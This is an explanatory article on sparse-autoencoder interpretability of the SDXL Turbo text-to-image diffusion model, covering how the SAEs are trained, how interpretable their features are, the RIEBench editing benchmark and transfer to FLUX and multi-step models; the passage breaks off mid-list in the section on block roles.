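# Unpacking SDXL Turbo: sparse autoencoders for interpreting a text-to-image diffusion model

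## What did the researchers study, and how did they train the sparse autoencoders?

SDXL Turbo is an open-source neural network that turns a written prompt into an image, but nobody can tell from its weights how it does this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much smaller network trained on the numbers a large network computes internally. It rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few parts, each of which researchers hope a person can interpret. Researchers developed the technique mainly on language models. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied it to image generation. They trained SAEs at four places inside SDXL Turbo, then examined whether the parts are meaningful and whether strengthening or weakening them changes the image.

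### From noise to image

SDXL Turbo is a diffusion model, which means that it makes images by removing noise. The training procedure takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

The step number t, which runs up to 1,000, sets how much of the image remains in the noisy mixture x_t. The network learns to predict the noise ε from x_t by minimizing the squared error. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time.

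Doing this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, so *latent* diffusion models compress images first and denoise only the compressed version. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts from such models, lists their three usual components: a text encoder that converts the prompt into vectors, a denoising network called a U-Net, and a decoder that expands the result into a full image.

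Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) typically needs 20 to 50 denoising steps to produce a good image. In 2023 Axel Sauer and colleagues distilled it into SDXL Turbo, which needs one to four. They trained a copy of SDXL to match the original's predictions and to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, would classify as real. One-step mode also makes the model easier to interpret, because each part of the U-Net runs once per image and produces a single set of internal numbers to explain instead of several dozen.

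The U-Net has a down-sampling path that shrinks the image grid, a middle, and an up-sampling path that enlarges the grid again. Skip connections link matching parts of the two paths. The U-Net has 11 transformer blocks spread across these three parts. Each block contains several self-attention layers, which mix information between image locations; cross-attention layers, which bring in the text prompt; and MLP layers, which process each location separately.

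Surkov and colleagues studied four of the 11, named down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1, because removing them changed images most. Each name gives the path and then the position along it, counting from zero. All four work on a grid of 16 × 16 locations. SDXL Turbo's images measure 512 × 512 pixels, so each location corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. Goodfire, an interpretability company that built on this work, compares the 256 patches to tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes.

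### Why not look at single neurons?

At each location, a block's contribution is a list of 1,280 numbers. A single number, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. This tends to make it hard to understand the network by looking at what makes each number large.

The leading explanation is superposition. On this account, a network represents each concept as a *direction* in the space of all 1,280 numbers, and it uses more directions than there are numbers. Only 1,280 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can fit if they may overlap slightly. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that d dimensions can hold at least exp(dε²/8) unit vectors with no two having a dot product above ε (here a small tolerance, not the noise). With d = 1,280 and a tolerance of 0.25, that comes to exp(10), or about 22,000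 directions.

The drawback is interference, since activating one concept slightly activates others. This is manageable as long as few concepts are present at once. A mention of Michael Jordan, for example, activates "person" and "played basketball" but almost no other concepts. If this account is right, individual neurons are the wrong unit to study, because each neuron contributes to many directions.

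It also suggests a remedy: searching for a dictionary of directions such that every internal vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. An SAE searches for this dictionary through training, without labels or a list of concepts to find. The training does not reward directions for making sense to people, so experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### The method, step by step

**The input.** A transformer block adds something to what it receives and passes on the total. Surkov and colleagues trained on the added part, the *update*. For the location in row i and column j,

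ΔD_ij = D_ij^out − D_ij^in

The block's full output also includes what earlier parts of the U-Net contributed. Subtracting the input leaves only what this block added, so the researchers can attribute a feature to a particular block.

**The encoder.** Write h for the update at one location. The encoder computes a score for each of n_f features, then throws most of the scores away:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act))

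W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and b_pre and b_act are learned offsets. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any negative scores among those kept to zero. The resulting list s contains the activations, at most k of which are nonzero.

**The decoder.** The SAE then rebuilds the update from those few activations:

h′ = W_dec s + b_pre = b_pre + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_n f_n (with n = n_f)

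The columns of W_dec (f₁, f₂ and so on) are the feature vectors. Each is a direction in the same 1,280-dimensional space as the update, so researchers can later add one back into the model.

**The loss.** Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets to minimise

L = ‖h − h′‖² + α‖h − h′_aux‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. Many earlier SAEs needed an extra penalty to limit the number of active features, and researchers had to tune its weight. TopK, which Leo Gao and colleagues used on language models in 2024, sets that number directly.

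The second, auxiliary term deals with dead features. A feature that never reaches the top k doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training on the first term alone never changes it. Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as dead after it had stayed at zero for 10 million training examples. The auxiliary term trains the 256 highest-scoring dead features to produce their own reconstruction, h′_aux, which pushes them towards becoming useful. Its weight α is 1/32. The researchers found no dead features at the end of training.

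The researchers trained one SAE per block and shared it across all 256 locations, so a feature has the same vector everywhere in the image. Its activations form a 16 × 16 map that can be overlaid on the image. The SAE processes each location separately, but it can still pick up on context because self-attention has already mixed in information from the rest of the image.

### The sizes involved

The researchers used SDXL Turbo to generate an image in one step for each of 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a large collection of machine-written image captions, and stored the updates as training data. Each image has 256 locations, so there were 384 million vectors for each block, or nearly 500 billion numbers.

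The standard SAE has n_f = 5,120 features, four times the length of the input, and k = 10. Instead of 1,280 numbers, each location is described by which ten features are active, 0.2% of the dictionary, and how strongly. The two weight matrices together hold about 13 million weights, far fewer than the model under study has.

The choice of prompts probably affects which features the dictionary contains. LAION-COCO captions are plain descriptions, many of them of products, and a typical one is "The women's pink sneaker is shown." A visual idea that rarely appears in images generated from such captions is unlikely to get its own feature.

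The team wrote a software library, SDLens, to collect and alter the updates, and released it with the trained SAEs. The project page, EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, links to a public demo with more than 20,000 features, which is consistent with four dictionaries of 5,120 features each.

### How good is the reconstruction?

Ten features cannot reproduce an update exactly, so Surkov and colleagues measured the loss in two ways. Inside the network, they measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the updates that the reconstruction captures. To see the effect on finished images, they generated images from 100 random LAION-COCO prompts with one block's update replaced by its reconstruction, and compared them with the originals.

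For that comparison they used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. It runs both images through a trained vision network and compares the network's internal responses, which matches human judgement better than comparing raw pixels does. A score of zero means no difference. They also reported the average difference per pixel, summed over the three colour channels, with a maximum of 765.

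| Block (k = 10, n_f = 5,120) | Explained variance | LPIPS | Average pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 73.7% | 0.258 | 65.0 |
| mid.0 | 58.8% | 0.163 | 44.0 |
| up.0.0 | 64.2% | 0.162 | 42.1 |
| up.0.1 | 67.1% | 0.145 | 39.8 |

The block with the highest explained variance, down.2.1, also shows the largest change in the image. Down.2.1 is early in the U-Net and strongly influences the image, so even a modest reconstruction error there can visibly change it. A poor reconstruction of mid.0 has a smaller visible effect. High explained variance therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE has kept what matters for the image.

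The researchers call the deviations minor and the LPIPS scores fairly low, but this is hard to judge without a reference value, such as the LPIPS between two unrelated images. Between 26% and 41% of the variation is missing. Some of it may belong to weaker features that did not make the top ten, some may belong to concepts that the dictionary lacks, and some may not have the form of a sum of directions. The explained variance alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

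Explained variance increases with both the number of features in the dictionary and the number that can be active at once, k. For down.2.1 with 5,120 features, it rises from 67.8% at k = 5 to 78.8% at k = 20. With k held at 10, it rises from 62.8% with 640 features to 73.7% with 5,120. But a description with more active features is harder to read, so the researchers chose k = 10 as a compromise.

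The missing share shaped how they edit images. Suppose they had taken the reconstruction, changed one feature in it, and put the result back into the model. The image would then have changed for two reasons, the edit and the reconstruction error, and nobody could have separated them. They left the original update in place instead and added the feature vector to it:

ΔD′_ij = ΔD_ij + A_ij f

Here f is the vector of the chosen feature, and A_ij sets how strongly to add it at each location, with negative values subtracting it. The edit leaves whatever the SAE failed to capture in the update. It therefore cleanly tests whether a feature vector affects the image, but not whether the features together fully explain what the block does, since the part the SAE missed still affects every edited image.

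Most of the case-study figures, in which people examine features one by one, use the team's first working SAEs, with k = 10. The later editing benchmark uses the SAEs that the researchers call their best, which have k = 160 and the same dictionary size. These SAEs allow 16 times as many active features at each location, and because they were trained separately, they have their own dictionaries. Evidence that people can interpret the k = 10 features therefore may not apply to the k = 160 features.

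### Publication, and the claim to be first

Six researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, posted the first version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 28 October 2024, under the title *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*. By the fifth version, of 27 October 2025, it had been renamed *One-Step is Enough* and had gained the editing benchmark, tests in other models and two more authors, Antonio Mari and David Bau. It appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) call it the first investigation of SAEs for interpretability in text-to-image diffusion models.

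That needs some qualification, because Gytis Daujotas had come close earlier in 2024. His post *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* applied an SAE to CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in a shared space, where an image is close to a caption that fits it. Researchers use this closeness, called CLIP similarity, to score how near two images, or an image and a text, are in meaning. Some diffusion models take a CLIP embedding of an image as their input. Daujotas found features in these embeddings for golden retrievers, pairs of things, image borders and styles, and he changed the generated images by editing these features. His follow-up, *Case Study* (2024), appeared on 5 August, almost three months before the EPFL preprint.

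Daujotas used SAE features to interpret and steer a diffusion model's images before Surkov and colleagues did, but he applied his SAE to the model's inputs and did not look inside the denoising network. Surkov and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss his work, explaining that training inside the network lets them intervene on a chosen block and a chosen part of the image. Their claim to be first looks sound if it covers only SAEs trained inside the network. The project page, which refers to SAEs *within* text-to-image diffusion models, fits that narrower claim better than the abstract does.

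In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, another paper at the same conference, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) write that nobody had yet used SAEs to gain insight into the generative process of diffusion models. Taken literally, this claim is wrong, because the EPFL preprint of October 2024 had already done so. But they may be referring only to the complex, multi-step process that they study.

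## Can people interpret the features, and do the features change the image?

Training produces numbered but unnamed features. To find out what a feature stands for, Surkov and colleagues looked at where it is active, then changed it and checked how the picture changed. They needed both kinds of evidence because a feature could be active on every picture of a tent without helping to draw it.

### Four ways to look at a feature

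A heatmap overlays a feature's activations on one image, with red for the highest activation and blue for the lowest one above zero. The colours are relative to that image, so a red area is not necessarily a strong activation for that feature.

The researchers find a feature's top-activating images by averaging its activation over all 256 locations of each image in a large collection, then ranking the images by that average. A person can then look for what the highest-ranked images have in common. On EPFL's project page, the top images for feature 0 of down.2.1 show folders. Averaging favours things that fill the frame, so a close-up of a folder will usually rank above a picture of a desk with a folder in one corner.

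These two methods show only what a feature occurs together with. The other two change the model's computation. Activation modulation strengthens or weakens a feature where it is already active:

ΔD′_ij = ΔD_ij + β s_ij f

Here s_ij is the feature's activation at that location, and the experimenter chooses β. Setting β to −1 subtracts exactly what the SAE attributes to the feature. The researchers measured the effects of much stronger edits, with β = −10, −5, 5 and 10. At −5 the feature's coefficient changes from s to −4s, so its contribution is reversed and four times as large. If this makes an object vanish from the picture, the feature vector clearly affects the object, but setting β to −1 might not have been enough to remove it.

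For an empty-prompt intervention, the researchers run the model with no prompt, discard one block's update and put a single feature in its place at every location:

D_ij^out′ = D_ij^in + γ k μ f

Here μ is the feature's average activation when it is active, and γ adjusts the strength (usually 1, with 0.5 and 2 for comparison). The factor k, set to 10, makes up for the absence of the other features that would normally be active at the same location. The other blocks run as usual.

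In their conference slides, Surkov and colleagues say this technique is new to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, and that nobody has explored it in language models. The images also serve as thumbnails for the features, and Goodfire adopted them for its map of features, where one appears when the user hovers over a point. But the technique uses a block update made of a single feature, at ten times its usual strength and identical at all 256 locations, which is very different from what the model computes for an ordinary picture.

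### The sloth at the barbecue

The researchers tried all four methods on a prompt for a cinematic shot of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a BBQ party. They inspected the features in each block with the highest average activation on the generated image.

Several of the top features in down.2.1 are easy to interpret. Feature 1674 is active on the chains of lights in the background and 4608 on the umbrellas and tents, and turning down either feature removes the objects it is active on. Feature 4539 is active on the sloth's face, which looks like something from an animated film, and turning it down makes the face disappear. Feature 4751 is active on the suit, and turning it down changes the type of suit.

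The prompt doesn't mention umbrellas, tents or lights. The model added them, presumably because they suit a BBQ party, and the SAE has features for them. People can therefore inspect the features to identify parts of the scene that the prompt doesn't name.

The researchers chose these features because they activated strongly, not because the edits worked well, which makes the example more convincing. But the example is a single picture and covers only a handful of the block's 5,120 features. The researchers used automatic measurements for the rest.

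### Do a feature's top images resemble one another?

If a feature stands for one thing, the images that activate it most should be alike. The researchers call this specificity. To score each feature, they drew ten images at random from the 5% that activate it most and averaged the CLIP similarity of all 45 pairs. Random images score 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt score 0.89.

The latest version of the paper also gives scores for individual neurons:

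| Block | SAE features | Neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

For down.2.1, the researchers added a second comparison, principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. The top 50 PCA directions score 0.66, about the same as neurons. Including more directions lowers the score, and with all of them it is 0.58, barely above the score for random images.

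The SAE features score higher than the neurons in every block, but the difference in mid.0 is small. It is probably not due to chance, because the average covers 1,280 features and the margin of error is below 0.01. But individual scores vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for features and 0.07 for neurons. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random feature scores higher than a random neuron only about 60% of the time in mid.0, compared with about 79% in down.2.1.

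The first version of the paper compared the features only with random images, not with neurons or PCA. This is a weak test, since neurons pass it too. The scores were also lower, ranging from 0.62 in mid.0 to 0.71 in down.2.1, with a random baseline of 0.50. The baseline has since risen about as much as the scores, so the higher scores do not mean that the features are more specific. But the same-prompt score is 0.89 in both versions. The researchers may have carried it over from the earlier measurement, in which case it is not quite comparable with the new scores.

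CLIP similarity is also limited for this purpose because it compares whole images. A feature for shirt collars could be perfectly consistent and still get a low score because the people, poses and backgrounds differ. Two product photos on a white background could get a high score for reasons unrelated to the feature.

SAE features also generally did better than neurons in a different kind of test on another image model, FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash describe what a feature's top images had in common, then judge whether individual images fitted the description. A few neurons, however, had exceptionally high scores.

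Shabalin and colleagues also tested ITDA, which builds its dictionary from stored examples instead of training one. Its scores were similar to the SAE's, but the researchers saw a clear difference when they looked at the features. The ITDA features mostly captured general properties such as colours and textures, while the SAE features captured objects such as hats and faces. The researchers warn that their automatic scoring may pick up on simple traits like colour. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature represents anything as definite as an object.

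### Captions written by GPT-4o

Specificity measures whether a feature's images have something in common, not what it is. To name the features of down.2.1, the EPFL researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. For each feature, they gave it five images in which the feature was inactive, a series of images with increasing activation, and the five images with the highest activation. (The paper gives the series as four images in one place and nine in another.) They also supplied copies of the activating images with the inactive regions masked. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and then a caption of at most 15 words.

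Some captions are clear, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" for feature 9. Others, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure" for feature 5110, are so broad that it is hard to say what would count as a mistake.

A caption can also misidentify what a feature's images have in common. GPT-4o labelled feature 1 "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", but EPFL's project page describes its images as kitchen islands, and the conference slides call it "kitchen tables". One of its top images comes from a prompt about a kitchen with an island and bar stools, and another from a prompt about an unfinished bar with stools and a wooden counter. "Counters with stools" may be a better description, since an unfinished bar isn't a luxury kitchen.

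The researchers first checked whether the captions fit the images. CLIP similarities between a text and an image are much lower than those between two images, so these scores need their own reference points. The captions score 0.21 on average with images from their feature's top 5%, compared with 0.12 for random images. Images generated from the captions score 0.25, which the researchers treat as the upper bound. The captions' average is therefore about 70% of the way from the random score to the upper bound. This test is somewhat circular, though, because GPT-4o wrote each caption after seeing some of the images that activate the feature most.

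The causality test avoids that problem by comparing each caption with the feature's empty-prompt image, which GPT-4o had not seen. The average similarity was 0.19, so the captions, which were written from ordinary images, also fit images that the model makes from the feature vector without any prompt. This is better evidence than the sloth example that the vectors of down.2.1 tend to produce what they seem to represent, because the test covers the block's features in general. The evidence would be stronger with a stricter baseline than the 0.12, which comes from ordinary images. Comparing each caption with the empty-prompt images of *other* features would show how much of the match is specific to the right feature.

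The last test concerns sensitivity, meaning whether a feature is active when it should be. For each feature, the researchers searched LAION-COCO for the 100 prompts closest in meaning to the caption, generated an image from each, and counted how often the feature was active:

| Part of the image where the feature is active | Prompts matching the caption | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| more than 0% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
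| more than 10% | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| more than 30% | 0.27 | 0.001 |

The features are far more active on matching prompts than at random. The low score in the bottom row may not be a failure, since sunglasses rarely fill 30% of a picture. The top row is more troubling, because in 40% of the images the feature is not active at any of the 256 locations. Features also differ widely, with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.32.

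The researchers suggest that the captions may be wrong or imprecise, especially for subtle features, and that SDXL Turbo sometimes fails to draw what the prompt describes. The SAE may also be responsible, since a relevant feature may miss the top ten at a location if others fit better.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, explain that such a test is inconclusive if it relies on a description of the feature, because a bad description is hard to tell apart from a feature that stays inactive when it should be active. Their own test, on language models, used no description. They gave a language model texts that activate a feature, had it write similar ones, and checked whether the feature was active on the new texts.

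Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, only 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, but nobody could have identified those 82 from their top examples alone. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the instructions, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They think this is because the descriptions are sometimes too general. If GPT-4o's captions have the same weakness, the features of down.2.1 may be more reliable than the 0.60 suggests. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with images, using prompts modelled on those that activate a feature instead of prompts that match its caption.

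In the first version of the paper, the EPFL researchers wrote that GPT-4o's short captions were unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects. They therefore have captions only for down.2.1, so all three caption tests cover just that block. They chose it because its features were the easiest to describe, so the results probably can't be extended to the other blocks.

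The captions also give little information about weak activations. GPT-4o was told that some images might not fit the concept and that those with stronger activations would offer the clearest clues. If a feature were strongly active on sneakers and weakly active on unrelated things, GPT-4o would probably still caption it "sneakers", and the specificity score could still be high because it uses only the top 5% of images. But activation modulation changes the feature wherever it is active, including where it is weakly active and nobody has checked what it represents.

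### When a feature lacks the expected effect

Even when a feature's top images have an obvious theme, they don't always predict what changing the feature will do. The researchers found this with features 2648 and 1604 of up.0.0. More generally, they saw no connection in that block between the features' top images and their empty-prompt images. Such a feature may reflect something that earlier parts of the network have already determined, or it may affect the image only in combination with other features.

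The effect can also depend on the prompt. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that an anime-style feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for a prompt like "A person". Subtracting features sometimes worked but removed only small details. The researchers suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it relates to what the earlier layers have already begun to represent.

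The features of down.2.1 seem to depend less on a suitable prompt, since many of them produce a matching image when the prompt is empty. But those experiments set each feature to ten times its usual strength and use nothing else from its block, whereas in an ordinary image it acts together with many others.

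## Do the features edit images better than simpler methods, and do they work in other models?

A feature can be easy to interpret but of little use for editing images. Surkov and colleagues therefore built RIEBench, a benchmark that tests edits made during generation by moving in features from a second generation. On the same edits, the SAE features did not clearly outperform two methods that need no SAE.

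### How RIEBench edits an image

RIEBench adapts PIE-Bench, an earlier image-editing benchmark in which each example pairs a prompt with an edited version of it. One example changes "a cute little bunny with big eyes" to "a cute little pig with big eyes", and the edit should turn the bunny into a pig while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

SDXL Turbo generates both images from the same noise. The pig generation is the source, which supplies the features, and the bunny generation is the target, which receives them. Grounded SAM2, a program that finds and outlines objects named in a text, marks the animal in each image.

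The benchmark then has to choose which features to move. It averages each feature's activation over the denoising steps and over all locations inside the outline, giving s_src for the pig and s_tgt for the bunny. It divides each average by the total for all features in the block, and takes the difference:

γ = s_src / Σ s_src − s_tgt / Σ s_tgt

Here is the calculation with invented numbers and a dictionary of only three features:

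| Feature | Pig: activation (share) | Bunny: activation (share) | Score γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| snout | 6 (0.6) | 0 (0.0) | +0.6 |
| long ears | 1 (0.1) | 12 (0.6) | −0.5 |
| big eyes | 3 (0.3) | 8 (0.4) | −0.1 |

The division matters because one image may have higher activations overall than the other. The raw activation of "big eyes" differs by 5 between the two animals, almost as much as that of "snout", although both animals have big eyes. Converting the activations to shares nearly removes this difference.

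The benchmark ranks all 20,480 features from the four blocks together. It adds the highest-scoring features to the bunny generation and subtracts the lowest-scoring ones. In the invented example, this adds the snout and removes the long ears. The amounts added or subtracted can differ between denoising steps.

Some edits in the benchmark use a different procedure. Removing a laptop from a picture of a lion at a table involves comparing the laptop with its surroundings in the same image, then subtracting the laptop's features and adding those of the background. For a change of style, the features are applied to the whole image.

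The score depends on how active a feature is, not on its effect on the picture. In the sloth example, the activity of two up.0.0 features did not match their effects. Ranking features by their measured effects might pick better ones, so RIEBench may underestimate what SAE features can do.

### SAE features against neurons and steering

The researchers took the first 50 examples in each of nine edit categories and kept 296 after checking them by hand. For each edit, they used CLIP similarity to measure how much closer the image came to the edit prompt, and LPIPS to measure how much the image differed from the original. A good edit gains a lot of CLIP similarity for a small LPIPS distance. Moving more features, or moving them at greater strength, usually increases both, so the researchers compared whole curves instead of single scores.

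LPIPS also counts changes that the user wants. Turning a photograph of a clown into pixel art has to alter the whole picture, while recolouring a raven does not. The curves can therefore show which method is better within a category, but not which category is easier.

The first rival method moves neurons instead of features. Each of the four blocks has 51,200 neurons across its ten MLP layers, and the researchers ranked these neurons in a similar way. The second method, steering, adds the block's whole update from the source object and subtracts the whole update of the target object, without selecting neurons or features. The user can adjust only the strength.

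| Edit category | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | neurons best when the image changes a lot |
| Add object | 27 | all three similar |
| Delete object | 43 | all three similar |
| Change content | 21 | SAE features and steering beat neurons |
| Change pose | 20 | none works well |
| Change colour | 30 | SAE features and steering beat neurons |
| Change material | 26 | SAE features and steering beat neurons |
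| Change background | 46 | all three similar |
| Change style | 47 | SAE features and steering beat neurons |

Surkov and colleagues summarise the results as showing no significant differences in most categories, but they list exceptions in five of the nine. SAE features do better than neurons in four categories and worse in one, and they do not beat steering in any. With only 20 to 47 examples per category, the benchmark could easily miss a modest difference.

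Deleted objects often reappear elsewhere in the picture, perhaps because the target generation still uses a prompt that includes them. Poses are also hard to change because the benchmark essentially adds a constant vector to an outlined area. Making a cartoon dog jump up from the ground requires rearranging its body, and adding the same vector throughout that area doesn't specify where the legs should go.

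SAE features have one clear advantage over neurons, as an edit needs far fewer of them. The SAE edits changed between 40 and 640 features, while the neuron edits changed between 12,800 and 204,800 neurons, 320 times as many. The largest neuron edit changed every MLP neuron in the four blocks, so at that setting the method no longer selects among them.

A person could read through a list of 40 features, but not a list of 12,800 neurons. Whether the list of features would make sense is less certain, because the benchmark used the k = 160 SAEs rather than the ones from the case studies. The demonstration on EPFL's project page uses a k = 10 SAE and moves from 1 to 64 features, but it consists of prepared examples.

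The SAEs compare less favorably with steering. Surkov and colleagues call this simple baseline highly effective and note that SAE edits approach it as the number of moved features grows. The features add up to an approximation of the update, so moving all of them amounts to moving the whole update, minus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Someone who only wants the pig can use steering without training an SAE. An SAE is useful for finding out which parts of the update produce the pig, or for moving only some of them.

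### Finding a feature from a text query

RIEBench also has the practical drawback of needing a second generated image that already contains the desired object. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a text query, such as "red dress", to choose a feature.

Their method first collects, for each feature, the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different image. It converts the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, places images and texts in a shared space. A weighted average of these vectors represents the feature. To find a feature for "red dress", the method converts the phrase into a vector with the same model and picks the feature whose average is closest. This can return a feature for dresses in general, so a second variant first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress". The method then adds the chosen feature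 vector inside an outline of the dress.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases, with 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. A single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement of a baseline that, like steering in RIEBench, uses the activations of a second generation. That is impressive for one feature, but it is the best result among the configurations tested, and for every case the researchers tried several strengths and kept the best. The figure measures only how well the edited region matches the query, not how much the rest of the image changes. In one example, doubling the strength brought the dress no closer to the query but nearly doubled the change outside it. The researchers also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the results, which may favour features that score well with SigLIP 2 over those whose edits look right to a person.

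The subtraction improved the average match to the query in all the configurations, but it did not consistently protect the rest of the picture.

For this study Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two one-step image generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They varied the layer, SAE type and data preparation, and found that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately while using little of its dictionary. In such an SAE, many features lack the 64 images that the search requires. This is another reason not to judge the SDXL Turbo SAEs by explained variance alone. Their lack of dead features does little to show that they avoid this problem, because a feature counts as live if it is active at just one location in about 39,000 images.

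### From one step to many

The title *One-Step is Enough* refers to Surkov and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained only on one-step generations also work in longer ones. In one-step generation, the U-Net receives pure noise. In a longer generation, every step after the first receives a partly formed image, which was absent from the SAEs' training data. The researchers still report that explained variance stays high in 4-step SDXL Turbo and 20-step SDXL. According to their conference slides, edits also work well in both without retraining.

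One reason the features work in both models may be that Turbo began as a copy of SDXL. If distillation mostly preserved the internal directions, a feature vector learned in one model should represent much the same thing in the other.

Another part may be that a model's activations change slowly from step to step. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues measured this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older relative of SDXL, in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026). They recorded one block's updates at six points in a 50-step generation and predicted each update from the one before. A linear formula explained 67% of the variance. Putting each step's numbers on a common scale and assuming that nothing had changed explained 57%.

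The second figure is more relevant here, because a linear formula could predict the next step perfectly even if all the directions had changed. If more than half of the variation carries over unchanged, a dictionary learned at one step has a good chance of fitting the others. But this is an inference from a different model, and Yeung and colleagues did not test the SDXL Turbo SAEs.

Surkov and colleagues also suggest that their SAEs should work in most of the 8,700 adaptations of SDXL shared on Hugging Face. They compare this to research on model merging, where averaging the weights of several adaptations of one model can improve performance. The SAEs' success in SDXL itself makes their suggestion plausible, but an adaptation trained heavily on, say, anime could have moved the feature directions further than Turbo's training did.

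### Editing under classifier-free guidance

The original SDXL adds a complication. By default it uses classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At every step the U-Net runs twice, once with the prompt c and once without it (∅), and the program exaggerates the difference between the two noise predictions:

ε_guided = ε(∅) + w (ε(c) − ε(∅))

The guidance scale w is often well above 1. Yeung and colleagues, for example, used 7.5 with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

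Surkov and colleagues found that adding a tiger-texture feature to both runs had no visible effect, even at twice the strength they used elsewhere. Adding it only to the run with the prompt worked, but adding it there and subtracting it from the other run worked best.

The formula suggests why. Suppose that the feature shifts a noise prediction by δ, and that subtracting it shifts the prediction by −δ. With w = 7.5, the three options change the guided prediction as follows:

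- Added to both runs: δ + w(δ − δ) = δ
- Added only to the run with the prompt: wδ = 7.5δ
- Added to one and subtracted from the other: −δ + w(δ + δ) = 14δ

Guidance amplifies only the difference between the runs, so a feature present in both is not amplified. Real shifts will not be exactly equal and opposite, but the predicted order matches what the researchers saw. The third option may also work best mainly because it is stronger. Comparing it with the second option, run at a higher strength, would help settle this.

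### A new SAE for FLUX

FLUX is a transformer without the U-Net's shrinking and enlarging paths, so the SDXL features cannot be carried over directly. The researchers trained a new SAE on FLUX Schnell, the fast version of the model, again in one-step mode. They chose layer 18 because its activations were larger than those of other layers and changing it strongly affected the image.

The researchers collected training data from 1 million prompts. FLUX has 4,096 image locations at this layer, and they kept a random tenth of them for each prompt, which gave about 410 million vectors of 3,072 numbers each. The SAE has 12,288 features, of which 20 can be active at once.

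Surkov and colleagues then used these features in 4-step FLUX Schnell and in FLUX dev, a slower version that they ran for 25 steps. They repeated the RIEBench evaluation on FLUX Schnell but give only example images for FLUX dev. Those images show that some features carry over, but they are not enough to tell how many do.

The FLUX edits are also less precise than those in SDXL. The researchers added the feature vector to the output of layer 18 and of every later layer, because this gave high-quality results. A successful edit therefore shows that adding the vector repeatedly affects the image, but not that adding it at layer 18 alone could have produced the change.

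Xu and colleagues provide independent support for moving features from a fast model to a slower one. They used SAEs they had trained on one-step SANA-Sprint to steer SANA, its teacher model. Like SDXL Turbo and SDXL, these two models are closely related, so the result provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

### What one dictionary for all steps misses

Using the same dictionary at every step makes it easy to follow a feature through a generation. But a feature that becomes active at step 10 and stays active looks much the same at step 30, so it is hard to tell from its activation when it began to matter.

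Other researchers have handled this by studying the steps separately. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each point they studied in the process. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) also used SAEs to compare what diffusion models represent at different layers and steps. They checked their interpretations by training small image classifiers on the models' internal activations.

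Separate SAEs have separate dictionaries, so researchers have to work out which features correspond. Yeung and colleagues tried to use a single dictionary while keeping track of timing. They used their linear formula to predict each step's activations from the previous step's, subtracted the prediction, and trained one SAE on the starting activations and all the remainders. This removes most of what carries over from earlier steps, so a feature tends to be tied to the step at which something new happens.

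To test this, they took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench and switched from one prompt to the other at one of four points during generation. A simple classifier then predicted the switching point from the change in the SAE's activations, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 35% of the time with an ordinary dictionary shared across all steps, 45% with the new method, and 63% with separate SAEs for each step, trained on the same remainders. Separate SAEs have an advantage because the features that change already identify the step.

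The shared dictionary in this test was trained on all the steps, but the EPFL dictionaries were trained on only one, so the 35% may not apply exactly to them. The weakness also concerns interpreting the process more than editing it. When Yeung and colleagues used the different kinds of SAE to steer images, their method had the largest gain, but most of the differences were within the margin of error.

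## Does each block of the network have its own job?

Each of the four blocks has its own SAE, so researchers can also use the features to compare the blocks. Surkov and colleagues propose the following division of labour:

- down.2.1 sets the overall composition of the picture
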